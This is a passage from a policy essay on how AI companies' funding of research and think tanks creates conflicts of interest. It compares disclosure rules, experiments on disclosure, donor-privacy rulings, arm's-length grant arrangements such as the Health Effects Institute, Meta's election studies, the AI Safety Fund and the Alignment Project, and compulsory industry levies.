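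Authors also leave things out of their disclosures, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues found in social media research. Some omissions are innocent. A scholar whose salary comes from a think tank's general budget may not know that an AI company pays part of it.

### Court briefs

An outside group that files a brief in a federal appeals court (an amicus brief) must say whether a party to the case helped to write it or pay for it. The group must also name anyone else who contributed money for the brief, except its own members and lawyers. The funding requirement covers only money meant for that brief, so it doesn't cover an unrestricted $5 million grant, even if the donor is a party to the case and the grant pays the salaries of the people who wrote the brief.

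A committee of judges and lawyers considered closing part of this gap. Its draft rule would have made a group disclose that a party had supplied at least 25% of its revenue. Eid (2025), the committee's chair, recounts in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules* that supporters expected such a group to favour its donor, and some wanted a 10% threshold. Opponents thought the rule would be a burden to follow and doubted there was much of a problem. The committee voted five to four to drop the proposal. The imagined grant, at 17% of the think tank's revenue, would have been covered by a 10% rule but not a 25% one.

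The doubt about whether a problem exists comes partly from the lack of disclosure itself. Groups don't have to reveal general funding from a party, so nobody can count the briefs from groups that have it. The committee's minority also gave little weight to objections from people who would have had to make the disclosures.

The courts planned a more modest change, but it did not take effect in December 2026. The committees withdrew it in March because of a clause that would have made groups name recent members who had given more than $100 towards a brief. Under the current rule, a donor can join a group on the day it pays for a brief and remain anonymous. The clause would have ended this, but *Report of the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules* (Eid, 2026) explains that it might also have discouraged new members from contributing. The committee removed the clause by five votes to one.

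According to the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure's *Summary of the Report of the Judicial Conference Committee on Rules* (2026), the revised version went to the federal courts' policymaking body in September. It would require groups to say more about their history and whether a party owns or controls them, but they still wouldn't have to disclose general grants from a party. It also needs Supreme Court approval and a period of congressional review, so it could take effect in December 2027 at the earliest.

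Two groups funded by soda companies, the local NAACP chapter and the Hispanic Federation, filed briefs opposing New York's limit on large sugary drinks. The federal rule would not have applied because they filed in a state court. Even in a federal appeal, the groups would have had to name the companies only if the money was meant for the briefs.

### Experiments on disclosure

All of these rules assume that people make better judgements when they know about a conflict of interest. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this with 147 students in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Some students looked briefly at jars of coins from a distance and estimated how much money each held. They were advised by other students, who could see the jars up close and knew that each held between $10 and $30.

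The estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimators were accurate, while others earned more when the estimators guessed high. The researchers told only some of the estimators about this conflict of interest.

| How the adviser earned more | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High guesses, without disclosure | $20.16 | $16.81 |
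| High guesses, with disclosure | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure led conflicted advisers to raise their advice by another $4. Estimators who knew about the conflict were more sceptical, guessing $6.02 below the advice they received, compared with $3.35 for those who didn't know. But this extra discount of $2.67 was smaller than the $4 increase, so their guesses were $1.33 higher. They also earned less than the estimators who didn't know.

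The researchers suggested two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. Advisers who expect people to discount their advice may exaggerate to make up for it. They may also feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same researchers found further evidence that people consider biased advice more acceptable once the adviser has disclosed the conflict of interest.

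The advisers in the coin experiment couldn't refuse the conflict, had no reputation to protect and never had to face the people they had misled. A think tank, by contrast, can turn down a grant, and it will want the same officials to trust it next year. When Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict in *Nothing to Declare* (2014), those who would have to disclose it were more likely to avoid it. Disclosure rules may therefore have much of their effect by making some grants too embarrassing to accept, before anyone reads a disclosure.

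Other researchers have not always found the harmful effect either. Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters found in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* (2013) that disclosure made little difference in their experiment. Sah later found that disclosure could make advice less biased when advisers' work setting reminded them to put their clients first. The experiments are a reason not to rely on disclosure alone, but they don't show that it usually backfires.

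Two randomised studies looked at how experts respond to information about research funding. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, varying both the quality of the trial and its funder. The 269 doctors who replied trusted company-funded trials less and were less willing to prescribe the drugs. They marked down company-funded trials whether the trials were rigorous or weak, so the funder's name didn't help them tell good sponsored research from bad.

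Leslie John and colleagues (2019) ran their experiment at a working medical journal. They showed some peer reviewers the authors' conflict-of-interest statements and withheld them from others. The statements made no detectable difference to the ratings across 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts. The doctors in the survey may have reacted more strongly because each summary was short and the funder was one of the few things that varied. A regulator reading a long technical comment is probably more like the journal's reviewers, and might barely notice a line about the commenter's donors.

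### Records that researchers can use

Disclosure can be useful even if officials ignore it, because it lets researchers look for patterns across grants. The two main studies of corporate giving, one on committee seats and one on comments to regulators, relied on the grant lists that private foundations must file. If the companies had given only through LLCs or donor-advised funds, neither study would have been possible. Even with the lists, Bertrand and colleagues describe the grants as "hard to trace".

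These lists cover less than a third of corporate giving, because companies give most of the money directly. Because the AI companies chose different legal forms for their giving, researchers will be able to study the OpenAI Foundation's grants from its tax returns, but will learn the details of grants by Anthropic's fund only if the company or the recipients publish them.

Grant records could also help regulators decide how much weight to give a grantee that agrees with its donor. The coin experiment suggests that people don't discount advice by the right amount without help, so regulators would benefit from knowing how often grantees agree with their donors. Researchers can work that out only if they have access to grant records.

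### The right to give privately

Donors may have good reasons to stay anonymous. In the 1950s Alabama demanded the membership list of the NAACP, whose members risked violence and losing their jobs if their names became known. The Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the state could not have the list, because the demand would discourage people from exercising their right to associate.

The court extended this protection to charities' donors in 2021. California had required charities to send its attorney general the names on Schedule B, supposedly in confidence, but the state had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of these lists online. The court struck down the requirement by six votes to three. It held that a government compelling disclosure must have an important purpose and tailor its demand narrowly to it. California had collected names from every charity but seldom used them to investigate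 fraud.

In April 2026 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for First Choice, a group of anti-abortion pregnancy centres in New Jersey whose donor information the state's attorney general had subpoenaed. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court rules for First Choice in landmark donor privacy decision* (2026) explains that a nonprofit can now challenge such a subpoena in federal court. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that these demands can discourage people from associating even if only officials would see the names, according to Mother Jones' *Supreme Court Just Made It Harder to Investigate Anti-Abortion Crisis Pregnancy Centers* (2026). The court didn't decide whether this subpoena was lawful and sent the case back to the lower court.

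None of these rulings struck down the requirement that private foundations publish their donors' names, and the court has repeatedly upheld disclosure of campaign donations. But the rulings would make it hard to require every nonprofit to name all its donors. Such a rule would also expose people who support small critics of AI companies. When OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project, it asked for the names of all the watchdog's donors. Some people might not give to such a group if they expected the company to find out.

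The argument for privacy is strongest for people who fear reprisals, and a large company that funds a think tank seldom has to fear them. The 1958 case concerned the NAACP's membership list. The same organisation's national office later published a paper denouncing electricity companies that funded its local branches and then sought their support.

A narrower disclosure requirement might therefore survive in court. An agency could require any group that comments on a draft rule to name each company that would be affected by the rule and that supplied more than a set share of the group's income in the past two years. Individual donors would remain private, and officials would have the companies' names while they were still considering the comments. The agency would need to include gifts made through donor-advised funds and LLCs, since a company could easily switch to one of those to hide its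 giving.

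## Grant arrangements that keep the donor at a distance

Disclosing who paid for a piece of work doesn't reduce the donor's control over it. Arm's-length funding is meant to remove some of that control, usually by putting another body between the company and the researchers so that the company doesn't choose the grantees or control what they publish. These arrangements vary a lot, and several self-described independent ones leave the company in charge of at least one important decision.

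### Five decisions and their safeguards

| Decision | Safeguard | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | An outside body sets the priorities, or applicants propose their own | The donor has already fixed the subject by choosing what kind of fund to create |
| Choice of grantee | A committee that the donor doesn't appoint picks the winners | The donor helps to choose whoever appoints the committee, or the committee shares its outlook |
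| Access to data or models | Researchers hold the raw data, or have a right of access that the donor can't withdraw | Only the company's staff know what data exist |
| Publication | The contract lets researchers publish without approval | The company delays or redacts the results, or publicises its own version of them |
| Renewal | Several unrelated funders, an endowment or a long fixed term | All the funders come from the same industry |

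A donor can influence research by controlling just one of the five. A company that controls only renewal can wait for the results and then stop funding the researchers it dislikes, as drug companies did when they cancelled Winkle's contracts over stricter tests of heart drugs. A company that controls only the topic can leave everything else to a scrupulous committee and still shift what a field studies. Publication rights mainly guard against a funding effect and do little to prevent an agenda effect.

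### The Health Effects Institute

In the late 1970s, the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers disagreed about whose research on exhaust fumes to believe. In 1980 they launched a nonprofit, the Health Effects Institute, to produce science that both would trust. According to its *HEI Sponsors*, the institute typically receives balanced funding from the agency and the worldwide motor industry.

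The sponsors of the Health Effects Institute influence it only at a distance. According to a presentation by the institute, the head of the EPA and the main industry sponsors agree on who sits on its board. The board appoints two committees of scientists without the sponsors' approval. One committee chooses research projects by competition. The other reviews the finished work, and the institute publishes every result, positive or negative, along with the reviewers' commentary.

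The two sponsors also have opposing interests. The EPA has to defend its rules in court, while the vehicle makers would usually prefer looser ones. Each therefore has a reason to object if the other gains too much influence, a check that would be missing if two car companies shared the cost.

The institute's hardest test was the dispute over the Six Cities study. Douglas Dockery and colleagues at Harvard followed about 8,100 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. In 1993 they reported that the death rate in the most polluted city was 26% higher than in the cleanest, after adjusting for smoking and other risks. The EPA relied heavily on this study and a larger one by the American Cancer Society when it set its first limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups disputed the findings and, with their allies in Congress, demanded the raw data. Harvard refused because it had promised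 the participants confidentiality.

Harvard instead asked the Health Effects Institute to organise a re-analysis. The institute picked a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, which received the original records under the same promise of confidentiality. The team first checked samples of the data against the questionnaires and death certificates. It then recalculated the results and tried many other statistical models, adding factors that the Harvard researchers had left out.

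In 2000 Krewski's team reported 28%, almost the same as the original figure. The team also published findings that complicated this result. The risk was concentrated among people with less education, and deaths in the Cancer Society's data were also associated with sulphur dioxide, a different pollutant.

The institute got half of its core money from an industry that stood to lose from stricter air quality rules, yet it published a result that supported those rules. This is good evidence that the sponsors could not block an unwelcome finding, although one famous case doesn't show how the institute's other projects would have turned out with different funders. The political dispute continued, and in 2018 the EPA, under a new administration, proposed to base its rules only on key studies whose data were publicly available, which could have excluded the Six Cities study.

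The re-analysis was possible because a university held the data. A comparable check on an AI company's account of how people use its chatbot would need records that only the company has. The institute has since extended its approach to oil and gas, where its sponsors include ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips. HEI Energy's *Sponsors* promises the same independent selection and review.

### Meta's election studies

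Access to data was the main weakness of Meta's studies of the 2020 US election, which tested how Facebook and Instagram affected people's politics. When it announced the project, Facebook (2020) promised not to pay the outside researchers or restrict their questions or conclusions. Two academics who already chaired committees at Social Science One, a body that arranged access to Facebook's data, picked 15 others. The academics promised to publish the results in journals that anyone could read for free.

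The project's own observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, spent more than 500 hours in its meetings and held 41 interviews with members of the two teams. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Wagner called the work rigorous and trustworthy, but he described it as "independence by permission" and did not recommend it as a model for other projects.

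The outside academics had the final say on research design, interpretation and wording. Meta paid for the studies. It kept the raw data, so the academics checked code and watched Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen. The company could object on privacy or legal grounds. It also refused to let the academics test whether new features they invented reduced polarisation, which limited the experiments to changes such as switching off the usual ranking of posts.

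Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. He saw one incident that fits this description. Academics working on one paper asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After a journal accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that another team was using a different kind of network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding.

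Meta also influenced the order in which the papers came out. Its researchers recommended finishing the experiments first, having told Wagner that these were the least likely to find large effects. In the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, he says one could read this as an attempt to make the absence of large effects the first big news. But experiments were also quicker to analyse and easier to publish in leading journals, and the academics agreed to the order. In a passage quoted by the university, Wagner wrote that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers".

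The first four papers appeared in July 2023. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, presented them as further evidence that Meta's platforms alone did not cause harmful polarisation. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* reports that the academics disagreed with the company's account. They had delayed Clegg's statement until the papers were out but had no control over what it said.

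A more serious dispute began in 2024 over one of the four papers. The study, by Andrew Guess and colleagues, compared Facebook's usual feed with one that showed the newest posts first. The change had little effect on polarisation over three months, and the usual feed showed people less material from untrustworthy sources. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in the journal Science that Meta had introduced 63 emergency measures around the election, some of which changed how it ranked posts. They estimated that these measures had cut the share of misinformation in users' feeds by at least 24%. The experiment overlapped with the measures, so the feed it treated as usual contained less misinformation than Facebook's feed normally did.

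Newspapers had reported some of the measures at the time, and Guess and colleagues replied that their paper had acknowledged that a different algorithm might produce different results. The criticism also applies more to exposure to misinformation than to polarisation. Still, it shows how a company can affect a study without touching the text. Even though the academics controlled the analysis, Meta ran the feed they were studying and could change it for its own reasons.

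### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

In 2017, the cigarette maker Philip Morris International tried a more formal separation from its grantees when it pledged $80 million a year for 12 years to a new charity, the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. The foundation had its own board, and its rules barred the company from directing its research. Grantees could publish what they liked. Its first president, Derek Yach, had helped develop the global treaty on tobacco control at the World Health Organization (WHO). On paper, this arrangement was a great improvement on the research council that American cigarette makers had used to cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer.

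The WHO nevertheless told governments and health bodies not to work with the foundation. It objected partly because the foundation promoted research on moving smokers to less harmful products, and Philip Morris was investing heavily in such products. This focus was useful to the company even if nobody interfered with individual grants. The foundation's 2018 tax return also showed that it had spent more on communications (about $7.6 million) than on research grants (about $6.5 million).

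Philip Morris remained the foundation's only significant funder and roughly halved its planned payments in 2020. In 2023 it made a final payment of $122.5 million, and the foundation gave up further tobacco money and later changed its name. After that, the company could no longer use renewal to control the foundation, which had most obviously lacked protection against this. But many researchers had already refused to deal with the foundation, and the change in funding could not undo six years of choosing only from those who were willing.

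### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund lost its independent administrator partway through a round of grants. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the fund in October 2023 with several philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. The four companies had also founded the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers.

The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit that specialises in bringing opposing groups together, ran the AI Safety Fund at first. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* described this as independent administration. In November 2024, the fund's *RFP* (2024) told cybersecurity researchers that the fund was independent of its funders and would not exclude applicants for holding critical views of them.

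In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) states that the Forum awarded the second round that November, giving 11 recipients more than $5.2 million. Researchers who had applied to an independent administrator therefore received their answers from an association of the companies whose models they wanted to test.

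The Frontier Model Forum's member companies fund it through fees, and their representatives oversee it, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. Most of the six board members listed in the annual report work on policy or public affairs, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. The Forum says it doesn't lobby, but these board members' jobs involve how governments treat their employers.

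Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* says that the grantees came from more than 100 proposals through a "rigorous review process" but does not name the reviewers. Meridian may have finished much of the scoring before it closed. The grantees include Apollo Research and FAR.AI, which have both published unflattering test results for companies' models, so the Forum evidently did not exclude everyone whose work might embarrass its members. But an outsider cannot tell from the announcement whether the companies' representatives had a vote.

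The 2024 call was also limited to models that companies had already released, which excluded the ones outsiders know least about. Publication can depend on a safety check too. One first-round grantee wrote roughly 1,000 test prompts on bacterial weapons, and the Forum reports that their release awaits a review of whether they could help an attacker. The precaution is sensible, but the Forum doesn't say in its report who decides.

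Subtracting the two rounds from the fund's $12 million total leaves at most $2.8 million before running costs. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the rest will go to narrow projects on urgent problems.

### The Alignment Project

Britain's government set up a larger fund, the Alignment Project, in July 2025 to pay for research on making AI systems act as people intend. The government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, runs the project. It began with £15 million from governments, philanthropists and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later, and the total reached £27 million.

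The UK AI Security Institute publishes its own research priorities, so the companies do not formally set the topic. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101, and staff helped those applicants improve their plans. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 were funded.

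However, the rules could let a company finance only the projects it likes. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the UK AI Security Institute, promises a final panel independent of the staff who helped the applicants, but adds that each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria".

In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI describes its £5.6 million as a way to fund more of the proposals that reviewers had already vetted, with no influence on how the institute selects them. At the average grant of about £450,000, the money would pay for 12 projects. If the institute used it to fund the next proposals on its own list, OpenAI affected the agenda only by making those 12 projects possible. A published list of each project's funder and reviewer ranking would confirm this.

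The field is so small that experts without ties to applicants or funders are hard to find. The UK government named Yoshua Bengio and Zico Kolter among the project's advisers. Bengio founded LawZero, which won one of the 60 grants, and Kolter was on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit when the project began. The institute describes no role for the advisers in the selection, and neither tie is evidence of favouritism. Excluding everyone with such ties would remove many of the people best able to judge the proposals.

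Grantees under the government's own contract gain independence from the companies but depend heavily on the state. The standard agreement from Britain's science department, DSIT, gives recipients ownership of what they produce and lets them spend the grant on publishing it. They may not spend the grant on lobbying, though they may give evidence to Parliament. The government can change the scope of the work, refuse to let a grantee accept matching funds from others, and end the grant on 30 working days' notice. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends that projects it funds directly last four to six months, and the notice period is short even for those. Other funders in the coalition may use different contracts, so a project financed by a company may have weaker or stronger rights.

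The project's future is also uncertain. The UK AI Security Institute had said that applications would reopen in summer 2026, but it now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely this year. It does expect to offer other academic grants.

### The arrangements compared

The table scores each arrangement by its formal rules. "Independent" means the company has no formal say, "shared" means it has some, and "unclear" means the public descriptions don't give enough information to tell. The table includes Anthropic's economics fund, for which the company chose the topics and has not named a selection committee.

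| Arrangement | Topic | Grantee | Data or models | Publication | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health Effects Institute | Shared | Independent | Independent | Independent | Shared |
| Meta election studies | Shared | Shared | Company | Shared | Company |
| Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, to 2023 | Shared | Independent | Independent | Independent | Company |
| AI Safety Fund, since June 2025 | Company | Company | Shared | Unclear | Company |
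| Alignment Project | Independent | Shared | Shared | Independent, on government contracts | Shared |
| Anthropic's economics fund | Company | Company | Shared | Unclear | Company |

The Health Effects Institute and the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World differ in only one column, yet the institute became a trusted referee while many health researchers shunned the foundation. The institute was funded by industry and by a regulator with the opposite interest, while the foundation depended on a single company. Adding up the scores would hide this difference.

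The Alignment Project comes closest to the Health Effects Institute, but the British government is less naturally opposed to AI companies than the EPA was to car makers. The government wants AI companies to invest in Britain, and its AI Security Institute advertises "priority access to top models", which the companies provide.

### What recipients can do alone

A think tank or research group can protect itself without waiting for donors to reform. One way is to cap any single funder's share of its income. If the cap is a fraction *c* and everyone else gives *E*, the most it can accept from one funder is

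*E* × *c* / (1 − *c*).

A group with $6 million from other sources and a 25% cap can accept $2 million from an AI company. If another donor then withdraws $1.5 million, the limit falls to $1.5 million, and the group must turn down $500,000 from the company just when it needs the money. A sensible rule would allow the group a year or two to get back under the cap.

Caps on individual funders can also fail to account for interests shared across an industry. Four AI companies could each give 25% and together provide all the funding without breaking the rule. OpenAI contributes about 21% of the Alignment Project's funding. If the total includes Amazon's computing credits, worth up to £5 million, OpenAI and Amazon together may supply as much as 39%. A second cap on the combined funding from all companies affected by the group's work would address this.

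Reserves work best together with a cap on each donor's share of the budget. If a group has saved six months' spending and loses a donor who gave 25% of its budget, its savings can fill the gap for two years. If the donor gave 96%, as Coefficient Giving has for Epoch AI, the same savings last just over six months. A permanent endowment would be safer but costs far more. An endowment paying out 5% a year would need $164 million to cover METR's 2025 budget of $8.2 million.

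Evaluators can also refuse payment from the companies they assess, but they then need other funding. METR refuses such payment, although it still accepts free use of the companies' models.

Researchers need the right to publish written into the contract before the work begins. In the late 1980s Betty Dong, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, agreed to compare a best-selling thyroid drug with cheaper versions. The contract barred her from publishing without the manufacturer's written consent. She found that the cheaper drugs worked just as well, and a leading medical journal accepted her paper. The company threatened legal action, the university declined to defend her, and she withdrew the paper in 1995. It appeared two years later, after press coverage and pressure from regulators.

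A better contract would give the company a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to point out errors and private or dangerous information. After that, the researcher could publish without the company's consent and say how much the company had removed. Small groups often lack the lawyers to negotiate such terms, so it would help if many of them insisted on the same standard contract.

### The price of distance

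Working through committees takes time. In 1986 Congress's audit office, the GAO, reported in *Air Quality Standards* that the Health Effects Institute, then six years old, had 49 projects, at a cost of about $15 million, and had completed four of them. The AI Safety Fund took about a year to go from its call for proposals to its second round of grants, long enough for several new generations of models to appear. The Meta collaboration was still producing results almost five years after the election (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), though the project's size explains much of the delay.

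A well-staffed body can move faster. The Alignment Project planned to make final decisions 16 weeks after opening applications, including a month for improving the shortlisted proposals. A company executive can approve a grant in an afternoon, but the difference matters little for research that takes two years.

Distance can also cut researchers off from the people who know the most. Wagner saw Meta's researchers readily advise the academics on methods, and the academics learned a lot from them about how the company stores its data. A committee with no industry contacts might fund a study of a problem engineers have already solved. The AI Security Institute partly avoids this by hiring former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but this brings back some of the shared outlook that distance is supposed to remove.

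Refusing money also has a drawback. The academics in the Meta project covered their own expenses, including research assistants and a public relations firm, and Wagner pointed out that researchers in many other countries could not afford to do this. A rule that only the best-funded universities can follow would narrow the range of people who study AI companies.

Donors may also give less when they get less in return. Vehicle makers had a good reason to pay for research they couldn't control, because the EPA was going to regulate them anyway and was unlikely to trust their own studies. AI companies face weaker regulators in the United States, so independent research is worth less to them. Some will pay for it because they want the answers or the credibility, but a company that mainly wants influence will choose a different kind of grant.

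### Compulsory levies

A levy compels unwilling companies to contribute. A formula sets how much each company pays, and a public body decides how to spend the money, so no company can reward a friendly researcher or punish a critic by changing its contribution.

An Italian law passed in 2003 requires drug companies to pay the national medicines agency 5% of what they spend on promoting drugs to doctors, not counting salaries. Part of the money buys drugs for rare diseases, and part pays for independent research on questions that companies have little commercial reason to study. Scientific panels choose the research projects. In the first three rounds, from 2005 to 2007, the agency approved about 150 studies at a cost of roughly €80 million.

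One of the trials it funded, ShortHER, tested whether nine weeks of the breast cancer drug trastuzumab worked as well as the usual year. The manufacturer had little reason to pay for a study that might cut the amount of the drug each patient used by more than four-fifths. The trial failed to show that the shorter treatment was as good, though patients who received it had less heart damage. The levy therefore changed what researchers studied, but the result did not go against the industry's interests.

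Such research can also be slow. ShortHER began recruiting patients in 2007 and published its main results in 2018. The agency called for proposals every year at first, but later did so irregularly. Companies have to pay the levy, but officials may still spend the money late or on something other than research.

In April 2025 Britain replaced voluntary donations from gambling companies with a levy. The companies used to decide how much to give for research and treatment, and which approved charities received it. They now have to pay a share of their takings, and a fifth of the proceeds goes to research through the country's public research funder. This is a closer precedent for AI, where companies also give voluntarily to people who study harm from their products.

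An AI levy would raise more if it were charged on company revenue than on lobbying fees. Washington lobbyists earned nearly $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, and a 5% charge on that, following Italy's formula, would raise about $6.5 million, less than METR spends in a year. A 0.1% charge on revenue would raise $50 million from a single company with $50 billion in sales. It would also be harder to avoid, since companies can relabel lobbying more easily than they can hide sales.

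The power to choose topics would then pass to the government, which has its own interests. Officials hoping to attract data centres might prefer research on spreading AI to research on restricting it, and a hostile administration could freeze the money, as the Trump administration did with university grants. To limit this, a levy could fund a body structured like the Health Effects Institute, with a board that the government and the companies must both accept and committees that neither side appoints. A law could fix the funding for ten years at a time.
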